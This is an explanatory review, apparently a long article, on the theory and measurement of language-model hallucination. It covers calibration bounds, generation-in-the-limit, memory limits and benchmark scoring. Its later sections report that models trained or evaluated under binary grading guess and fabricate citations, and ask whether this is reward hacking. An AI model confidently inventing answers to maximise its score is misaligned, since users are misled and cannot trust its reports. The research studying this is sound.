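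As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This confirms the direction of the effect but not a one-to-one relation. A calibrated model would have been wrong nearly all the time at a singleton rate of 100%, so these models must have been far from calibrated. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration increased with the singleton rate, but that the exact relation varied a good deal between models and datasets, and they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide.

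They then deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to a few training examples. In some bigram models, extra weight on 312 of 5,000 records halved the share of false output. They repeated the experiment with four Transformer models (two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2) fine-tuned on invented biographies. With T5-small and a singleton rate of about 28%, they trained normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. The share of false output fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions barely changed after that, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

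This fits the theory, in which a model can reduce its errors by moving probability from doubtful statements to ones it has learned well. But the effect depended on the architecture. In both GPT-2 models, extra weight late in training increased the share of false output, and extra weight at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. Today's chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5. Miao and Kearns also acknowledge the drawback that a model may keep bringing up the facts its developers repeated.

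### Giving up calibration, or adding data

In *Innovation*, Nishant Das and Piyush Srivastava show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid the errors. They keep Kalai and Vempala's framework, including the assumptions that facts are sparse and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any nonzero probability to a statement outside its training data.

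Every hallucination is an innovation, because the training data contain only truths. The converse almost holds, because if there are at most K true statements and |U| unseen ones, any particular unseen statement is true with a probability of at most K/|U|. A model that can generate even one unseen statement can therefore generate a false one, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. Das and Srivastava also show that if K/|U| is one in a million, then with 99% confidence at least 99.99% of a model's novel output is false.

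The model that always states 1 January is not calibrated, yet it still invents birthdays. Within this framework, a model can be certain to avoid errors only by producing nothing beyond its training data, as the silent model does.

Under these assumptions, a larger corpus can't make a model's novel output true. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, which uses a weaker form of regularity, becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough, so it left open the possibility that more data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava rule this out by proving a bound on the false share of novel output that doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. More data can still reduce the total number of errors, because a larger corpus covers more of the source and a calibrated model then needs less novel output to match it.

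Their missing-mass bound is much weaker than their innovation bound because it divides the missing mass by K + 1. For a source with a million facts, it guarantees an error rate of only about a millionth of the missing mass.

Das and Srivastava ran an experiment like Miao and Kearns's on invented biographies, and every novel record their models produced was false. They also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked a person and four language models to judge the output. The share of output judged bad closely tracked the share that was novel. But the judges decided only whether each text was a review, not whether its contents were true, so this experiment is better evidence about nonsense than about confabulation.

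### When unseen statements are not all alike

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the training data gives no reason to believe one unseen statement over another. That is nearly true for birthdays, but clearly not in the sciences. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that a model would have almost no chance of stating a new truth under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions.

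They replace the assumption with a "frontier" of candidate statements, each of which has a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. A model that draws from the frontier produces, on average, between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β) true statements (discoveries) for every false one (hallucination). That is one discovery per hallucination if each candidate has an even chance of being true, and one for every nine hallucinations if each has a 10% chance.

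To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted an output as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries, so the missing mass that allows a model to invent facts apparently also allows it to produce new true ones.

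This narrows the argument for unavoidability. Where the world has regularities that a model can learn, its claims that go beyond its training text can become more accurate. Guessing is nearly hopeless only for arbitrary facts, such as a person's date of birth, which better training won't make predictable.

### Which systems the theorems bind

Kalai and colleagues limit their result in a heading of the 2025 paper, "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Strictly, the inequality also holds for an assistant, since an assistant is a probability distribution over answers too. But post-training doesn't have to keep δ small, and OpenAI's curves for GPT-4 show that calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, at least on multiple-choice questions.

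Their counterexample to the claim that confabulation is inevitable is a question-and-answer database with a calculator. The theorem can be used to calculate how much coverage this system loses. Suppose that the database contains every answer in a large training set with a singleton rate of 0.2, that the source always answers, and that users ask each question as often as the source raises it. About 20% of users' questions will then concern facts that the database lacks. The system abstains on these, so its coverage is about 80%, δ is about 0.2, and the lower bound on its error rate falls to zero.

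A system can't answer many questions about birthdays missing from its training text without making errors, because a guess at an unseen birthday is right once in 365 times. The missing mass, which is the probability that a fact drawn from the source is absent from the training text, therefore limits every system on arbitrary facts. A calibrated model will get some of these facts wrong, and a system that never errs must leave questions about them unanswered. The problem is worse if users ask about obscure people more often than the source mentions them.

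The database proves that a system can answer a large share of questions without confabulating, but not that a neural network can. A database can check exactly which facts it holds, whereas a language model has to estimate from its own computations whether it has learned an answer. The model's developers also have to reward it for abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests penalize abstaining.

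Several simplifications in the theorems could matter in practice. The version with prompts assumes that the training data consist of dialogues with the same mix of questions that users will ask. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails or when the training data contain falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala, however, mention that real documents contain many related facts, which might make models hallucinate less than the idealised setting requires.

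### The puzzle of invented references

References to papers and books that don't exist are among the best-known confabulations. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites studies in which models fabricated between 18% and 95% of references, depending on the model and how the researchers asked.

The singleton account doesn't predict that models will invent references. Authors want their papers to be read, so a typical paper appears on their web pages, in their CVs, in several indexes and in other papers' bibliographies. Even a paper that nobody cites may appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not statistically necessary, except perhaps references to very recent work. A lower bound near zero is compatible with any error rate, so models can still invent references, but those errors need another explanation.

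Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, meaning that the network represents information badly even though it was in the training data. Their general inequality also covers this case. If no model of a given type can classify texts well, no model of that type can generate them well, however much data it has. They illustrate this with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Its prediction depends only on the words "out of" in both cases, so if the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

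A better model can remove errors of this type. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. No improvement to the model, however, can recover the missing birthdays, because the data never contained them.

Measurements on references fit this explanation fairly well. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to recommend computer science papers and compared the accuracy of the references with each paper's citation count. Accuracy rose with citations, and the model reproduced references almost word for word only for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. A fact may therefore need to appear many times in the training data before a network stores it reliably, although citation counts are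 only a rough guide to how often a reference appears there. The required output format also gave the model no way to answer "I don't know", which probably increased the number of invented references.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that changes to pretraining might correct invented references without any post-training. They also see a case for letting a model consult a database of facts while generating text, even if the database contains only the model's training data. Such a database could not help with a birthday missing from that data, but it could supply the title of a paper that appears many times in the data and that the model failed to retain.

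## The arguments from breadth and from limited memory

The singleton bound applies only to calibrated models and doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Two other arguments that confabulations are unavoidable don't assume distributional calibration. One starts from the requirement that a model be able to produce the full range of valid statements, and the other starts from a model's limited capacity to store facts.

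### Generating without knowing the language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an algorithm and an adversary. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, so it can stand for all the true statements about some subject. The algorithm has a list of candidate languages and can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. The adversary secretly picks one candidate, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears.

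After each revealed string, the algorithm outputs a string that the adversary has not yet shown. It receives no feedback on whether its output was valid. The algorithm achieves generation in the limit if, after some finite number of steps, everything it outputs belongs to K.

In an older version of the game, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the algorithm has to name K. Gold showed that no algorithm can do this even for some simple families of languages, because the algorithm sees only valid strings and may never discover that its guess is too large. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families make it possible.

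A small family of candidate languages whose strings are integers, simplified from one in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's paper, shows the difference. For n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the language Lₙ contains every integer from −n upwards, so L₃ contains −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and so on. One more candidate, Z, contains all the integers.

Generation is easy here. Once the adversary has revealed the number 5, every larger number must be valid, because every candidate that contains 5 also contains all the numbers above it.

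Identification is impossible. Suppose the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. K might be L₀, so a successful algorithm must eventually guess L₀. When it does, the adversary reveals −1 and continues with the positive numbers until the algorithm guesses L₁. Then it reveals −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so K is Z, but the algorithm has made infinitely many wrong guesses and so never settles on Z.

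Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is nevertheless possible for every countable list of candidates, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An algorithm that simply generates from the first candidate that fits the examples can fail. If Z comes first on the list and K is L₃, no example ever contradicts Z, so the algorithm may keep producing numbers outside K, such as −10.

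Their algorithm looks for "critical" languages, which fit the examples and lie entirely inside every earlier candidate that fits. K becomes critical after finitely many steps and stays critical. Every critical language further down the list is then a subset of K, so the algorithm can safely generate from the last critical language it has found. For example, if the list is Z, L₀, L₁ and so on, and −3 is the smallest number revealed, the critical languages are Z and L₃, and the algorithm generates from L₃.

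The drawback is that the output is narrow. If K is Z, this algorithm never produces a number below the smallest one it has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan observed that in general the algorithm may draw its output from thinner and thinner parts of K, and they compared this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output.

### Validity against breadth

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that for many families of languages, a generator must give up breadth to stay valid. A generator's range is the set of strings to which it gives positive probability. The generator has breadth if its range eventually includes every unseen string in the target language K, and it is consistent if the range eventually includes nothing else. If a family is not identifiable in the limit, no generator that works token by token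 can have both properties for every K in the family.

The table compares two simple strategies for the family of integers.

| Range of the generator | If K is L₃ | If K is Z |
|---|---|---|
| All integers from the smallest one seen upwards | Valid and complete once −3 has appeared | Valid, but always missing infinitely many integers |
| All integers | Always includes invalid numbers such as −4 | Valid and complete |

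A cleverer strategy could handle these two languages, but none works for Z and every Lₙ at once. The adversary can reveal 0, 1, 2 and so on until the range matches L₀, then reveal −1 and continue upward until it matches L₁, and so on. If this goes on forever, K is Z, yet the range repeatedly matches sets that each lack infinitely many valid numbers. Removing Z from the list would remove the problem, because the smallest number revealed would eventually identify the correct Lₙ.

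The general proof turns a generator into an identifier. If the generator's range eventually matched K exactly, one could identify K by comparing the range with the candidates, string by string. For a non-identifiable family, that contradicts the results of Gold and Angluin. The comparison requires a way to decide whether a generator could output a given string, which is always possible for token-by-token models. Kalavasis and colleagues report that later work, by Charikar and Pabbaraju and by themselves, extended the impossibility result to generators for which this cannot be decided, under a variant of Angluin's condition.

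The impossibility remains even when the requirement is weakened to let the generator omit any finite number of valid strings, as long as its range eventually stops changing.

The breadth theorem concerns what a generator could ever output, not how often it errs. A model that gave a single falsehood a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would count as inconsistent, though no user would ever see the falsehood. Kalai and Vempala, by contrast, bound the rate of falsehoods. The breadth theorem is therefore weak evidence about how often a chatbot confabulates, but unlike their bound, it applies even to models that are far from calibrated.

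### Dropping full breadth, or adding falsehoods to the data

The demand for full breadth is the easiest one for a critic to drop. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a hierarchy of tasks between generation and identification, graded by how much of K the generator must cover. Kleinberg and Wei proposed a measure of this coverage in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). They put the strings of K in a fixed order and measure what fraction of them the algorithm ever outputs.

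They later found an algorithm that reaches a density of one half for every countable list while making only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal half the strings before the algorithm gets to them. This result is much more encouraging, but it counts everything the algorithm outputs over an endless run in which it keeps receiving examples. Developers release a model after a finite amount of training, so the range at a single moment is closer to what users get. In the integer example with K = Z, the cautious generator lacks infinitely many valid numbers at every moment.

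A critic gives up coverage here, as a model does when it abstains. A model that abstained on numbers below the smallest one it had seen would be honest but incomplete, and the theorem allows that.

The other assumption that can be challenged is that the algorithm sees only valid strings. Gold showed that an algorithm can identify K from any countable list if it also sees invalid strings and every string is correctly labelled. In the integer example, it would guess Z until it saw a number labelled invalid, such as −7. K must then be one of L₀ to L₆, and the algorithm could tell which from the smallest valid number, which it would eventually see. Kalavasis and colleagues use Gold's result to construct a generator that is both consistent and broad, and they take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback.

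That support is limited because the proof assumes that every possible string eventually arrives with a correct label, whereas human raters check a tiny share of what a model might state. A single label in the integer example also rules out many candidates because they follow a regular pattern, but learning that one person was not born on 3 July reveals nothing about anyone else's birthday.

### What a permitted rate of error buys

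Kleinberg and Mullainathan require errors to stop eventually. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows the algorithm to err forever, provided that the share of steps with a wrong output is at most β in the limit.

For a countable list of languages, the permission isn't needed, because an algorithm can already succeed with finitely many errors. It matters for uncountable collections, which are too large to put in a numbered list. One of the paper's examples uses an infinite tree in which every node has two branches and a node at depth d holds d strings. Each language consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the root.

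When the adversary reveals a string from some node, the node's other strings must be valid too, so the algorithm outputs one of them. It has to guess only when the adversary has revealed all of the node's strings. Revealing every string in 100 nodes takes at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps, so the algorithm makes at most 100 errors in that many steps, or about 2%. After 500,500 steps it has made at most 1,000, or about 0.2%. The error rate falls towards zero, but the errors never stop, because the adversary can always continue along the branch that the algorithm did not guess.

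A variation forces a higher error rate. Suppose each language contains four strings from every node on its path. All languages through the node share three of these strings, and the fourth comes from a pool of eight. Each node now has five branches. The adversary reveals the three shared strings first. After each of the first two, the algorithm can safely output another shared string. After the third, and again after the pool string, it can only guess, and the adversary can make both guesses wrong. Half of the outputs are therefore false, and no algorithm can do better. By changing the proportions, Panigrahi and colleagues construct, for every β above 0, a collection that an algorithm can generate with error rate β but no lower.

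Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. For example, K might be any set of positive integers that contains every power of two. An algorithm can output unused powers of two forever without error. But the powers of two can make up a vanishing share of K, and any other number is a guess, which the adversary can make wrong by leaving that number out of K. So even an algorithm that is allowed to be wrong all the time can't be sure of covering more than a vanishing share of K.

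The hierarchy's relevance to real models is uncertain. Any family of languages that grammars or computer programs can describe is countable, so the hierarchy exists only where the world contains infinitely many arbitrary choices. Birthdays are somewhat like this. But the adversary chooses each branch to defeat the algorithm, whereas ordinary facts don't depend on what a model guesses. If a coin toss decided each branch of the two-way tree, the algorithm could guess the right branch about half the time. The positive result for countable lists guarantees only finitely many errors, but for an infinite list it sets no advance limit on how long they continue.

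### Storing facts in limited space

None of these generators can run out of memory. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) limits memory and simplifies everything else. In its setting, the training data contain every fact and no errors. The model doesn't generate anything and only has to judge whether a given statement is one of the facts. Every other statement counts as false. The facts are random, so no rule can replace storing them.

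Computer scientists call this task membership testing, and a standard tool for it is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom published in 1970. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. It uses several fixed scrambling rules, called hash functions, each of which turns any statement into a position in the row. To store a statement, the filter sets the bits at that statement's positions to 1. To test a statement, it checks whether the bits at its positions are all 1.

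Take an invented filter with 12 bits and three hash functions:

- "Ada was born on 3 March" goes to positions 2, 5 and 9, and the filter sets those bits to 1.
- "Ben was born on 14 June" goes to positions 4, 5 and 11, so bits 2, 4, 5, 9 and 11 are now 1.
- "Dan was born on 8 July" goes to positions 3, 5 and 9. Bit 3 is still 0, so the filter correctly rejects the statement.
- "Chloe was born on 1 May" goes to positions 2, 4 and 11. All three bits are 1, so the filter accepts a statement that nobody stored.

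A Bloom filter accepts every statement it has stored and some fraction of those it has not. With 10 bits per stored statement and seven hash functions, that fraction is about 0.8%.

Guo and Li determine how little memory any such system could use, whether it is a filter or a neural network. Let μ_K be the distribution of the system's scores on facts and μ_N the distribution of its scores on non-facts. When facts are a vanishing share of all plausible statements, the minimum memory per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another:

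bits per fact = Σ μ_K(x) · log₂(μ_K(x) / μ_N(x))

A system that accepts every fact and a share q of the non-facts needs log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. This much is enough because a rule that accepts a random share q of all statements will accept n particular facts with probability qⁿ. Finding a rule that accepts them all therefore takes about (1/q)ⁿ tries, and recording which rule it was takes n·log₂(1/q) bits. At 7 bits per fact, the system accepts 1 non-fact in 128, and each further bit halves that share.

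Even an error rate of one in 128 produces many errors, because there are many possible falsehoods. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so a system with that error rate would accept about three wrong dates per person.

### The confident errors of an optimal store

A model usually has degrees of confidence, so Guo and Li also study systems that give each statement a probability of being a fact. They score these systems by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability placed on the correct verdict. They prove that the best system with limited memory gives every fact the same high confidence, gives a share q of the non-facts that same confidence, and gives the remaining non-facts zero. One might instead have expected such a system to be unsure about many statements.

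With 7 bits per fact, and equal weight on facts and non-facts, it is optimal to assign about 99.2% confidence to every fact and to 1 in 128 non-facts. This confidence is well calibrated in a test with equal numbers of facts and non-facts, since 128 of every 129 statements that receive it are true. No confidence threshold can filter out the errors without also rejecting every fact, because both receive the same confidence.

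To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small Transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some non-facts received the same high scores as facts. The score distributions of the model with one parameter per string implied about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for its losses. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real book identifiers (ISBNs). In twelve runs, the excess over the minimum was between 14% and 22%. When training put little weight on facts, the scores of the small Transformers spread out instead of gathering at one value as the theory predicts.

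These experiments support the theorem for the task it describes, but they don't show that a chatbot behaves the same way when asked an open question. The networks only evaluated strings, and they were trained on labelled non-facts, which ordinary pretraining text doesn't contain.

### Whether abstaining costs more memory

A system that may reject some of its facts can spend its memory on the rest. If it forgets a share f of the facts and accepts a share q of the non-facts, the minimum memory per fact is

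(1 − f)·log₂((1 − f)/q) + f·log₂(f/(1 − q))

The table applies this formula to a budget of 7 bits per fact.

| Facts forgotten | Non-facts accepted | Bits per fact for the same error rate with nothing forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 128 | 7 |
| 10% | about 1 in 315 | 8.3 |
| 50% | about 1 in 65,500 | 16 |

Abstaining requires extra memory only if the system must also keep all of its facts. If it may answer "I don't know" about half of the facts it was taught, the same amount of memory makes false acceptances about 500 times rarer. For birthdays, it would accept a wrong date for about one person in 180, compared with three wrong dates per person.

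Guo and Li write that the optimal strategy "is not to abstain or forget", but this conclusion depends on the log loss, which imposes an infinite penalty for giving a fact zero confidence. Under a scoring rule that penalized false acceptances more and forgetting less, the best system would forget more. The theorem fixes the trade-off between these errors, and the choice of scoring rule determines where on it the system ends up. That choice has to come before or during training, because applying a threshold later to the optimal log-loss scores can't move the system along the trade-off.

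Eliminating the errors completely seems harder, because the required memory grows without limit as q approaches zero, unless the system is allowed to forget every fact. Guo and Li conclude that there is no "reverse Bloom filter", which would sometimes forget facts but never accept a falsehood. This holds only in the limit of infinitely many plausible statements. For example, there are 10¹³ possible 13-digit numbers, and an exact list of 10,000 of them needs about 31 bits per number. With only 7 bits per number, a system could still store about 2,000 of the 10,000 exactly, reject everything else and never accept a falsehood.

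### Dropping fixed memory, or adding a database

Large models have billions of parameters, so they may not be short of space. Guo and Li estimate that their small Transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store 100 million facts at 20 bits each, which would reduce false acceptances to about one in a million.

They reply that there is much less space for random facts than the parameter count suggests. Grammar and reasoning help with almost every prediction, so training stores them first, and common training methods discourage pure memorisation. In the fine-tuning runs, the model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, though that method limits how much a network can change. They also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025) on 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was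 only about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times in training, and it invented details instead of giving no answer.

Unlike the singleton bound, the memory argument can explain errors about facts that the model has seen several times, such as the titles of little-cited papers. But nobody has measured how much space a commercial model devotes to such facts, so the theorem can't be used to calculate an error rate for any chatbot. Developers can also enlarge that space with bigger models or extra training on the facts, though both require more computation.

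Guo and Li acknowledge that an outside database removes the limit. A plain text file of the 10,000 numbers takes up about 140 kilobytes, and a program that searches it will never accept a number that isn't there. But the system no longer works on its own. It has to recognise when to search and what to search for, and its answers can be no better than the file's entries.

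## The case that scoring teaches models to guess

A model that never saw a fact, or had no room to store it, can still avoid an error by answering "I don't know", but assistants often invent an answer instead. Kalai and colleagues think this is largely because tests reward guessing. Developers compare models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Students also bluff in exams, but they learn elsewhere that bluffing can have bad consequences, whereas language models, on this view, are always being tested.

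The argument explains why confabulation persists after pretraining, not how it starts. Post-training could in principle remove all of a base model's invented facts, as Santosh Vempala said in a 2025 talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, but so far it hasn't.

### Why abstaining never wins under binary grading

Under binary grading, a response scores either 1 or 0, and every abstention scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes.

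Suppose a question has N possible definite answers and the grader accepts at least one of them. The test-taker doesn't know which, but assigns each a probability of being accepted. These probabilities add up to at least 1 because at least one answer is sure to be accepted, so some answer must have a probability of 1/N or more. Giving that answer earns at least 1/N of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

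Guessing a birthday gains only 1/365 of a point on average, but small gains add up over a long test. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one abstains on the other 30 questions, it scores 70, while one that guesses scores 73 and makes 27 errors on average.

The proof doesn't depend on how the test-taker works, so it also covers a model with a search engine whenever the search fails. But it assumes that every question has an acceptable definite answer. If the right response is that nobody can tell, guessing doesn't raise the expected score. The proof also describes a test-taker that tries to maximise its score, and it doesn't show how far training makes language models do that.

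### What a penalty for errors changes

The classic remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A test-taker whose best answer has probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from giving it. Answering beats abstaining when this is positive:

p > L(1 − p), which is the same as p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. With no penalty, t is 0 and guessing always raises the expected score. The table shows what happens at higher penalties when a hypothetical model is asked 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 60% chance on 30 and a 10% chance on the other 30. The best expected score in each row is in bold.

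| Penalty L | Threshold t | Answers all 100 | Answers the 70 likeliest | Answers the 40 likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **59** | 56 | 38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | **42** | 36 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −64 | 14 | **32** |
| 9 | 0.9 | −310 | −70 | **20** |

A grader can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns these into 0, 1 and −L, since L = t/(1 − t). If an abstention earns 0.75 points, for example, a model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

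No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. They therefore propose open rubrics, in which each test question states how errors and abstentions will be scored. The same question can then appear with different penalties, or with no penalty and an instruction to make a best guess. To score highest in every row of the table, a model must be told the penalty so that it can change which questions it answers.

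### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards that together cover ten benchmarks. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam are each a leaderboard for a single benchmark.

| Benchmarks | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
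| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Choosing the right option or matching the answer exactly | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | None |
| SWE-bench | A code change that passes the tests | None |
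| WildBench | A rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which could describe "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations. Several of the benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept wrong answers, so a bluff can earn points even in mathematics.

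The survey covers only ten benchmarks, as they stood in mid-2025. HELM also contains tests outside its main leaderboard in which "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer. A larger problem is that most of the ten mainly test reasoning, programming or following instructions. They can encourage confabulation about birthdays only if a habit of guessing at maths problems carries over to questions of fact. That is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it.

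### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, the factual test in OpenAI's post, has 4,326 questions, and its graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced the test in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and wanted models to skip questions they weren't confident about. Many people nevertheless report only the share of correct answers.

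Kalai and colleagues repeated the post's comparison of two OpenAI models, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to always make a best guess. Their figures for the plain questions differ somewhat from the post's, but the pattern is the same.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain questions | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, plain questions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
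| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is 4.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5 mini but makes almost four times as many errors. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error would reverse the ranking. Telling the models to guess also reverses it, because GPT-5 mini then answers nearly every question and gets slightly more right than o4-mini.

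The figures also suggest that GPT-5 mini chose fairly well when to abstain. On the plain questions, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. The instruction to guess added about 62 answers per 100 questions but only about 6 right ones, so roughly one in ten of the extra guesses succeeded. (This is approximate, since some of its other answers may have changed as well.)

### The open-rubric experiment

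In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects a developer's incentive to adopt a remedy for hallucination. They ran all the SimpleQA questions on four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

The remedy was a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first one; otherwise it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the score without the check and then with it. All the differences are statistically significant.

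| | Accuracy, plain questions | Penalty 1, plain questions | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty 1, stated in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

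With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the error rates can be calculated from the first two columns. On the plain questions, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

Under an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the instruction is never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 at that setting therefore comes from having a second attempt, not from abstaining. The result still shows that a developer could adopt a system that abstains when errors are heavily penalized without losing accuracy on tests that ask for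 a best guess.

The second column shows that a penalty favours the check even when the models aren't told about the penalty. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar reversal for another method that allows abstention. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the method lowered the score from 14.31 to 13.98 when errors carried no penalty, and raised it from −1.38 to −0.78 when each error lost a point.

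Kalai and colleagues also stated penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

This experiment, which involved no training, shows that someone who selects systems by accuracy has a reason to reject this remedy. It does not show that any developer did so, or that test scores caused the errors. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Developers can also resist the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the plain questions.

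### From test scores to training

A benchmark score is not a training signal, and the reward that developers use in training needn't resemble a leaderboard.

Kalai and colleagues reply that developers rely on the scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, so the scores influence the model even if training never uses them. Training often also grades answers the same way. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) explains that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the proof about binary grading applies directly to the reward.

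Mohamadi and colleagues also varied the reward when training a small model on logic puzzles, which it could answer with "I don't know". With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell below 2%. This is the most direct evidence that rewards can teach a model to guess, though it concerns mistakes in reasoning more than invented facts.

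The evidence on invented facts is less clear. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and the rest had none. A model that merely lacks knowledge should behave much the same on questions with obscure sources and questions with none, since it can't produce a genuine reference for either. If rewards had taught it to fabricate, its behavior on the two should differ, because an honest answer looks different in each case.

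Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7% in open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, but the rise was not concentrated on the questions where the reward account predicted it would be. Asking for citations also increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models overall. That fits the reward account, but it would also happen if post-training had only taught the models to follow instructions. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and a proof would require changing the reward during training.

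### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

An open rubric can reduce guessing only if models act on it, and several studies have found that they mostly don't. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models about penalties of up to 100 points per error, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

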